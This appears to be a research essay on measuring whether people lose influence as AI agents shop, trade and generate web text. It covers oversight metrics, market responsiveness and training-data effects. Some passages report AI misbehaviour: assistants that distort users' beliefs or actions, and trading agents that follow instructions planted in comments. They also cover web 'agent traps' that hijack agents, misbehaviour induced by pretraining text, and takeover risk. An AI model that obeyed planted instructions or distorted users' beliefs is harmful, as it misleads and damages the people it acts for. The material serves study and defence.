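Nobody has measured the share of corporate decisions made mainly by AI. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) lists figures that each industry would need to collect, including the share of AI-assisted decisions that people review, how often they override the AI, and how often someone later reverses an automated decision.

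The best data on approvals so far concern programmers. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its coding agent let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had partly switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in, so counting approvals alone would exaggerate how much control they had given up.

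Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Almost half of these actions were software engineering, so the figures are a poor guide to shopping.

Override rates are also hard to interpret. A low rate may mean that the agent is usually right or that people have stopped checking it. A company could find out which by occasionally planting an obvious mistake, such as an order for 40 kettles instead of one, and counting how many people catch it before the order goes out.

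### What people listen to, and what they think they do

The human share of widely consumed content is easier to measure in music than on the web, since streaming services log every play. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that fully AI-made tracks account for more than half of new uploads to Deezer on peak days, but only 1% to 3% of plays. Up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. If 85% still are, real people playing AI music account for 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so the share may well be higher on other services.

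Asking people what they consume would be much less reliable. In a survey of 9,000 people (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*), 74% of those who stream music thought their playlists contained no fully AI-made tracks. Yet nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one such track. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of users would be wrong about their playlists (74 + 57 − 100). The groups aren't quite alike, though, and one track in a large library is easy to overlook.

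### Who's in charge of a conversation?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for loss of influence in individual people by studying 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgments that aren't authentically hers, or acts against her own values.

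A conversation rarely reveals what somebody truly values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three kinds of disempowerment. An assistant that confirmed a user's delusion, for example, would count as severe distortion of reality.

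The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorting values or actions was rarer. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with under 1% of conversations about software.

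They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Some users had sent an AI-drafted message to a partner or relative and then told Claude "it wasn't me". They found evidence of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations, and evidence that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice often don't return to the same conversation to say so.

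Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had chosen to rate. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the assistant, its users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so approval ratings are a poor warning sign, much as fairness ratings were in Project Deal.

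The study doesn't measure whether people steer markets. By its definition, letting an agent choose a kettle isn't disempowering if the kettle suits the buyer. A buyer could also know what she wanted and act on it, but find that no shop sold it. The study does reveal a difficulty in measuring steering. If an assistant changes what its users want, shops may appear to follow people's wants when they are following the assistant. Researchers would also need to survey people who don't use assistants.

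### Influence without luck

People can get what they want without influencing anything. If a cheaper heating element happened to be quieter, for example, people who wanted quiet kettles would get them even if manufacturers ignored their wishes. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) therefore requires a measure of human power to distinguish steering from luck, and to have a meaningful zero and one. It criticises a well-known measure of power because someone who received rewards whatever she did would score highly without steering anything.

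One alternative, empowerment, measures how strongly a person's actions affect what happens later. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explains that checking whether an outcome is still possible isn't enough, because other agents may be the only ones who can bring it about. For instance, a shop might still stock quiet kettles, but only because an assistant's owner favoured them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines human power more broadly, as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. On that view, it matters whether shops would respond if people wanted something different, even if everyone is happy with today's kettles.

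For a market, a simple measure with these properties is:

responsiveness = change in offers caused by the change in wants / change in wants

Suppose the share of buyers who want a quiet kettle rises by 20 percentage points and, as a result, quiet models' share of the kettles on sale rises by 15 points. Responsiveness is then 15/20, or 0.75. It would be 0 if the offers didn't respond and 1 if they responded fully. Researchers would also need to find out how long the response took and which signal prompted it, such as orders, returns, ratings or complaints.

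In one small example, 45% of streaming users in a survey Deezer commissioned in November 2025 wanted to be able to filter out fully AI-made music. About 11 months later, in October 2026, Deezer announced a switch that would do this, available by the end of the year, apparently in response to the survey. Play counts could hardly have revealed this preference, because 97% of people in the survey couldn't tell two AI songs from a human one. But Deezer had other reasons to add the switch, because it sells AI-detection technology and presents itself as a defender of human artists.

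### One thousand orders

The same shop can look very different depending on whether volume, approval or responsiveness is measured. Suppose it receives 1,000 orders in a week, and agents fill in 400 of them. People approve 360 of those individually, 30 follow a standing rule such as "buy coffee filters when they cost less than $5", and 10 can't be traced to any instruction.

| What the indicator counts | Calculation | Result |
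|---|---|---|
| Orders that agents fill in | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| Orders that nobody approves individually | (30 + 10) / 1,000 | 4% |
| Orders that trace to no instruction | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |

The 40% figure is at most evidence of attention decoupling, and even that is uncertain because 360 buyers saw something before they approved the purchase. The 4% figure measures decision decoupling, though the people behind 30 of those orders made a decision when they set the rule. The ten untraced orders are the most likely to serve nobody, but each one needs investigating, because a forgotten agent may have placed it or the record of a valid instruction may have gone missing.

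None of the three percentages measures responsiveness. All 1,000 orders could follow clear instructions even if manufacturers had stopped making what people wanted.

Payment records could distinguish orders that a person approved individually from orders that an agent placed within preset limits. Google's AP2 standard, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a person approve the exact basket and payment when she is present. When she isn't, she approves a set of limits in advance, the agent signs the final order with its own digital key, and the shop's software checks the order against her limits. The shop and the agent may each be able to supply the record of what she authorised, and payment companies the record of the payment.

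A shop that follows AP2 has to reject an order without valid authorisation, so the ten untraced orders would mostly occur outside AP2. Agents that fill in ordinary checkout pages, as most did in late November, don't necessarily leave a record of authorisation. An auditor who looked only at AP2 orders could find almost no untraced orders and wrongly conclude that they were rare everywhere.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. Ten untraced orders in a random sample of 1,000 would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Even if the auditor found none, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%.

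### What each indicator can detect

The table runs from indicators of volume, through indicators of decisions, to the two that compare or track what shops offer.

| Indicator | Formula | Source and holder of the data | Latest value | How it misleads | Reading that would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot share | Bot page requests / all page requests | Server logs, held by network companies | 57.5% in June 2026 | One question can cause dozens of requests | None by itself |
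| AI text share | Pages with AI text / all pages | Public web archives, open to researchers | 23.6% in August 2026, from Visokay and colleagues | It ignores who reads the text or asked for it | None by itself |
| AI share of consumption | Plays or views of AI-made works / all plays or views | Usage logs, held by platforms | 1% to 3% on Deezer, unknown for the web | Bots can fake plays, and people may like AI-made works | For: it keeps rising although people try to avoid such works. Against: it falls when they do |
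| Unapproved orders | Orders nobody approves individually / all orders | Payment and agent records, held by shops, payment companies and agents' makers | Unpublished, but at most 0.4% for AI agents | People may approve without looking, or decide in advance | For: it rises while people miss planted errors. Against: people catch the errors and change their rules |
| Untraced orders | Orders with no known instruction / all orders | Instruction logs, held mainly by agents' makers | Unpublished | Lost records look like missing instructions | For: they persist after owners learn of them. Against: owners stop them |
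| Offer gap | Difference between agents' and people's offers − normal variation | Paired visits, which outsiders can make | Unknown for checkout prices | It misses changes that affect everyone | For: agents get worse offers. Against: no gap, including at checkout |
| Responsiveness | Change in offers caused by wants / change in wants | Surveys, plus catalogues and sales records held by shops | Unknown | AI may have changed the wants | For: it falls as agents choose more. Against: it holds steady |

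### An audit of offers

The correction for normal variation that Chen and colleagues used on web pages could also work for offers. For prices, the formula would be:

excess gap = agent's distance from the nearer human price − distance between the two human prices

Suppose two people see a kettle at $39 and $40. If an agent sees it at $41, the excess gap is $1 − $1, or zero. If the agent sees it at $45, the excess gap is $5 − $1, or $4. Without this correction, a comparison of web pages flagged 7.2% of sites by chance. With it, Chen and colleagues kept false alarms below 1% and still found 97% of the differences they had planted in a test.

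Their audit skipped shopping carts, and so did *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which assessed 330 merchants. Its automated visitors identified themselves truthfully, obeyed robots.txt, sent about one request a second and never opened a checkout page. Those are sensible limits for uninvited visitors, but they rule out comparing final prices.

Researchers could fill this gap with volunteers, for example by recruiting 200 households that already planned to buy something. In each household, a person and an agent would shop for the item at the same time and stop at the final payment page. The researchers would record which products each one saw, in what order and at what total price, and the person would then buy whichever item she preferred. The researchers would have to compare prices for identical products separately from the choice of product, since an agent might find the same low prices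 as the person but pick a worse product.

If the price differences between person and agent had a standard deviation of $10, 200 pairs would give about an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of $2.

A reassuring audit would find that agents paid the same prices as people, could reach the products people preferred, and chose something their users were happy to buy about as often as the users did when shopping for themselves.

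### When tastes change and agents don't

A natural experiment could detect changes that affect people and agents alike, which an audit would miss. Suppose a health warning makes many people want steel kettles instead of plastic ones, while agents keep their old defaults and go on choosing by price and rating unless told otherwise. Researchers could compare a market where agents make few of the choices with one where they make many. (These numbers are invented.)

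| | Agents choose little | Agents choose a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in share of buyers who want steel | 20 points | 20 points |
| Rise in steel's share of kettles on sale after six months | 16 points | 6 points |
| Responsiveness | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Agents may have caused only a small part of the 0.5 gap. If responsiveness in the second market was already 0.4 before agents arrived, and the first market hasn't changed, agents account for a fall of only 0.1. Researchers would also have to check that steel hadn't become cheaper in one market, and that the agents' makers hadn't changed the defaults without announcing it.

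They could then look for what prompted the change. If steel kettles appeared soon after users began to type "steel" into their instructions, manufacturers were responding directly to what people asked for. If steel kettles appeared only after buyers sent back plastic ones, the response came late and at some expense. If neither instructions nor returns had an effect, manufacturers might still learn what people want from the minority who shop for themselves.

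It's too early to run this test on a whole market, because agents place at most 0.4% of online orders. Even if those orders didn't respond to the new taste at all, the responsiveness of total sales would fall only from 0.8 to about 0.797. But researchers could already check whether steel's share rose as fast in agents' orders as in people's. Forter and Stripe have some of the records needed. The switch from travel to televisions in November suggests that agents' orders follow what users ask for, but it doesn't show whether they also follow preferences users don't state.

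Whole markets are also worth measuring now, while people still choose nearly everything themselves. Researchers can record how quickly manufacturers respond to them. Without that baseline, nobody could later tell whether a slow response was new.

The reverse experiment would look at updates that change agents' defaults while people's tastes stay the same, as one did with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If manufacturers redesigned their products after such updates but ignored changes in what people wanted, they would be following the agents.

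It would be reassuring if markets with many agents stayed about as responsive as before, and responded at least as quickly, even for features that users rarely mention, and if this held as agents' share of choices grew. A fall in responsiveness would be less worrying if it ended once buyers learned of the problem and switched agents. It would be most worrying if it grew with agents' share and continued after buyers had tried to correct it. Researchers should decide in advance how large a fall would count, since supporters of the disempowerment hypothesis could call almost any dip an early sign, and sceptics could dismiss it as noise.

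## Does the web's case matter for AI risk?

The web could matter for AI risk in two ways. What happens on it might be evidence about whether people will lose influence over much larger systems, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The web might also help cause that loss, for instance by supplying the text that future models learn from. Either could be true without the other.

### How much should an observation change our minds?

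An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the disempowerment hypothesis a 10% chance, so it is true in 10 of 100 possible worlds. Suppose also that bots come to make most page requests in 80% of the worlds where it is true and 60% of those where it is false. Bots would then be the majority in 8 worlds where the hypothesis is true and 54 where it is false. Someone who observes a bot majority should therefore raise their estimate from 10% to 8 in 62, or about 13%.

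Now suppose that shops' offers stop responding to buyers as agents take over the choosing, and that buyers can't reverse this. If that happens in 50% of the worlds where the hypothesis is true and 10% of the others, observing it raises the estimate to 5 in 14, or about 36%. The general rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if true / chance if false)

Even if the hypothesis is true, the second observation is less likely than a bot majority. It is still much better evidence, because the strength of evidence depends only on how many times more likely an observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

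Nearly all the evidence from the web so far is weak, because cheap AI would produce mostly-bot traffic, AI-written pages and fast growth in orders placed by AI agents whether or not people kept control. Three independent weak indicators would raise the probability of people losing control from 10% to about 21%, but these indicators share a cause, so each adds little once we know that AI is cheap and popular.

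The count of x402 payments is weaker evidence still. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million of these payments, made on one blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. In 85% of them, the money went from a wallet to itself or stayed within a group of linked wallets. The companies that relay the payments cover the fees, and reproducing the entire count would cost them only about $356,000. Just $188,000 demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name, though up to $20.3 million may have been genuine. The largest swings in volume came from operators switching their own campaigns on and off, not from machines trading for their own sake. Because the count is so cheap to inflate, it is about as likely under either hypothesis and does not change the 10%.

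The reassuring evidence is weak too. Agents' spending followed the American holiday calendar in November, but that would be expected even if the hypothesis were true, because people still pay for everything and agents place at most one order in 250. A search that failed to find the strong indicator would lower the estimate from 10% to about 6%, but nobody has yet measured responsiveness.

### Text that future models learn from

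AI developers train models largely on web text, and AI has written or edited a good part of that text. The best-known fear is model collapse, in which models learn from earlier models' output and get worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse is inevitable if developers train only on AI output, and that keeping enough human data is critical to avoiding it. The web still contains plenty of human text.

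*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a more alarming theoretical result, that synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better even when it makes up as little as 0.1% of the training data. Models have kept improving although their training data has very probably contained more AI text than that, so the result doesn't seem to describe how developers train them in practice.

Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions, some of which conflict. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), for example, defines a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model could be better than its predecessor and still have collapsed.

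Developers filter out most machine-made junk, but not all of it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in a maze of meaningless text. Common Crawl captured 53 pages of one maze in 2025, and one of them turned up in FineWeb, a public collection of training text. FineWeb's language filter correctly rated the page as English, with 98.5% confidence, but the text was a meaningless mix of the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas.

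Web text may also affect how models behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained fairly small models on varying amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The effect depended on the subject of the text, so developers could also use it to make models safer.

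Models can even pick up a trait from text that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model instructed to be obsessed with cats wrote sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too. The paper attributes this to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new tasks it tried, and offers a way to detect and prevent it.

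These experiments used the output of a single model with a deliberately planted trait, whereas web text comes from many models and people. A dangerous trait could cause severe harm this way only if it spread widely, persisted through later training and went undetected in developers' tests.

### Agents that trade without people

Payment protocols and digital wallets let agents pay without asking anyone, but this gives them less independence than it may seem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet only automates payments, and that whoever runs the server can still shut the agent down. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider agents that fund themselves a near-term possibility, but in April they found limited evidence that agents could keep this up for long.

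Agents that do have owners could still cause trouble by trading with one another faster than people can follow. In the Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ask how separate agents' markets should be from the human economy. They classify these markets by whether someone designs them or they emerge as people adopt agents, and by whether their boundary is permeable, so that money and crises can cross it, or impermeable.

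Shopping agents buy from ordinary shops with their users' money, which is creating a permeable market that nobody designed. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to continue by default, because no single company or government controls the boundary between the agents' market and the human economy. They think the biggest challenge of a permeable market may be that agents take people's jobs and entrench inequality. They also warn of contagion, in which a sudden failure like the flash crash of 2010 damages the human economy before anyone can react. As one remedy, they suggest a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money.

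They also acknowledge that a fully sealed market would be useless. Its agents couldn't buy real goods for anyone, and people couldn't influence it through payments, returns or complaints. That lack of human influence would create the closed loop described in the disempowerment hypothesis. Tighter sealing therefore helps protect against crashes but increases the risk that people gradually lose influence. A sensible boundary would slow rapid chains of trades but let people's orders and complaints through.

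In a follow-up, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues consider whether human-level general intelligence might first appear in a network of limited agents. One agent could gather market news, another extract figures from company filings and a third analyse them, together producing a report that none could write alone. Developers who tested each agent separately would miss what the network could do. They propose circuit breakers that raise the cost of trading or pause it when activity surges. They also recognise that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careless agents could win the business unless buyers paid extra for certified ones.

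Neither paper tests these designs on a real market. Agents' own markets are also still too small to have much effect on the wider economy. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that x402 handled $1.19 million in May 2026, down 77% from its peak in November 2025.

### When going back gets expensive

People can stop using agents only if they have something to go back to, and even then an earlier choice may be hard to reverse. Jedlička observes that this lock-in often comes less from better technology than from sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others. A shop that had closed its website to people might leave it closed for those reasons, even if customers disliked shopping through agents.

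*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people can't recover a skill they have completely delegated. This follows from the assumption that people relearn in proportion to the skill they have left, so those with almost none make almost no progress. Real societies may do better, because people can also learn from books, recordings and a few enthusiasts. In the model, doing a fifth of tasks without AI preserves 92% more skill than the baseline.

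The little direct evidence is more reassuring. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study of programmers in Italy during the country's temporary ban on ChatGPT. Losing access had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their work, and the less experienced programmers did better. But the study covered a short period, and people have since handed over much more of their work to AI.

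Dependence also exposes people to faults at companies they may never deal with. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes how a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 disrupted services worldwide, including ChatGPT. A shop that sold only through assistants could lose a day's orders in such an outage. That would be far from a catastrophe, but similar dependence in hospitals or power grids would be much more serious.

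### Many agents, few models

Agents that run on the same few models tend to share mistakes, and better models may not solve this. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They then removed the part of each decision that could be explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. More capable models were more alike in what remained. Models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies, so using models from several companies may protect people less than they would hope. The evidence is thin because the 21 pairs compared all came from the same seven models.

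The effect of adding more models follows from a formula for variance, a measure of how widely decisions scatter:

variance of the average = (1 − correlation) × variance of one model / number of models + correlation × variance of one model

In the study, a single model had a variance of 0.021. Averaging ten models would reduce it to about 0.011, but no number of models would bring it below 0.010.

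Similar behaviour among AI traders helped when their information was good. In simulated markets, prices followed true values more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. The researchers then showed every AI trader eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and instructing it to use the lower value. When AI made all the trades, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline, partly because the agents followed that instruction. Shopping agents face a similar danger, because anybody can put false claims or instructions on a web page.

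Opinions differ on how much uniformity matters. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found models' choices substantially more uniform than people's, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues for variety among models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), by contrast, argues that relying on one algorithm is less of a problem than critics suppose, and that a quick comparison with single-crop farming doesn't settle the question. In ordinary shopping, an error shared by many models might make a mediocre kettle the bestseller. Shared errors could do severe damage in finance, but the only evidence so far of AI traders causing such damage is a simulation.

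### What safeguards would preserve, and at what cost

Verified identity would let people trace an order to somebody answerable for it. Tomašev and colleagues would admit an agent to a market only after linking its digital identity to a legal owner. But Hadfield and Koh argue that the law rarely holds people liable for what they couldn't foresee, and that an agent with a very general instruction may do many such things. They also discuss making the agent a legal person with its own assets, like a company. Courts could then seize those assets to pay victims, but the law would also be recognising agents that might answer to nobody.

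Identity checks also reduce privacy and make it easier for a shop to block rivals' agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that would let an agent show it can afford a purchase without disclosing its budget. These proofs would also help in bargaining, since some agents have overpaid after revealing how much they could spend.

Spending limits are easy to implement, and some payment services already offer them. A $40 limit on total spending, not just on each order, stops an agent from ordering 400 kettles by mistake, but it doesn't prevent a regular $2 overcharge.

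Requiring human approval for large purchases would keep people deciding where errors cost the most. On Forter's network this autumn, 28% of agents' orders were for $200 or more and 4% were for over $1,000, so a $200 threshold would interrupt people about seven times as often as a $1,000 one. Requiring approval for every purchase would be impractical, because ten seconds of a person's time at $20 an hour costs about 6 cents, which may be more than an agent is paying for a piece of data.

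Tomašev and colleagues propose that software monitor every trade and place temporary holds on suspicious ones, with people reviewing only the hardest or most important cases. This saves time, but the monitoring software could miss the same problems the agents miss.

Disclosure of AI authorship would help readers who want to avoid AI text and developers who want to keep it out of training data. But honest writers would bear most of the burden. A kettle maker who used a model to correct her English might lose readers by admitting it, while a content farm could leave its text unlabeled.

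Shops could also be required to keep publishing offers that people can read, at the same prices agents get. This would preserve people's ability to shop for themselves and let outsiders check how agents are treated. It would cost little now, because most orders from agents already go through ordinary pages, but it would cost more if few people used those pages. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, and a working shop page is a modest example. Of these safeguards, this requirement probably preserves the most human influence for its cost. People would still have to use the page occasionally, because a seller learns nothing from a page that no one visits.

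### Is the web a distraction?

A critic could accept all of this and still think that AI safety researchers have more urgent problems than an agent that overpays for a kettle. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 AI risks. The experts estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming no additional safeguards, they gave dangerous AI capabilities 21.5%, and weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked only 20th by severity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also calls the risk of an AI takeover much more neglected than it should be.

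The critic is right that the more direct dangers deserve most of the effort. But the survey covered only five years, so a loss of influence that took decades would rank low even if it ended very badly. The same experts gave concentration of power an 18.0% chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also mention the argument that AI may weaken checks on power such as strikes, voting and consumer choice. The survey's percentages are averages of experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies, so the exact ranking shouldn't carry much weight.

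Research on the web also needn't take much away from other safety work. An economist who studies payment records would probably not otherwise be testing whether models can help build weapons. Some of the work would serve both purposes. Tomašev and colleagues warn of "agent traps", web pages that attackers design to hijack visiting agents. A reliable record of each agent's instructions and actions would help investigate these attacks as well as bad purchases. Web research and other safety work do compete for regulators' time and for space in new laws, and regulators and lawmakers should put the more direct dangers first.
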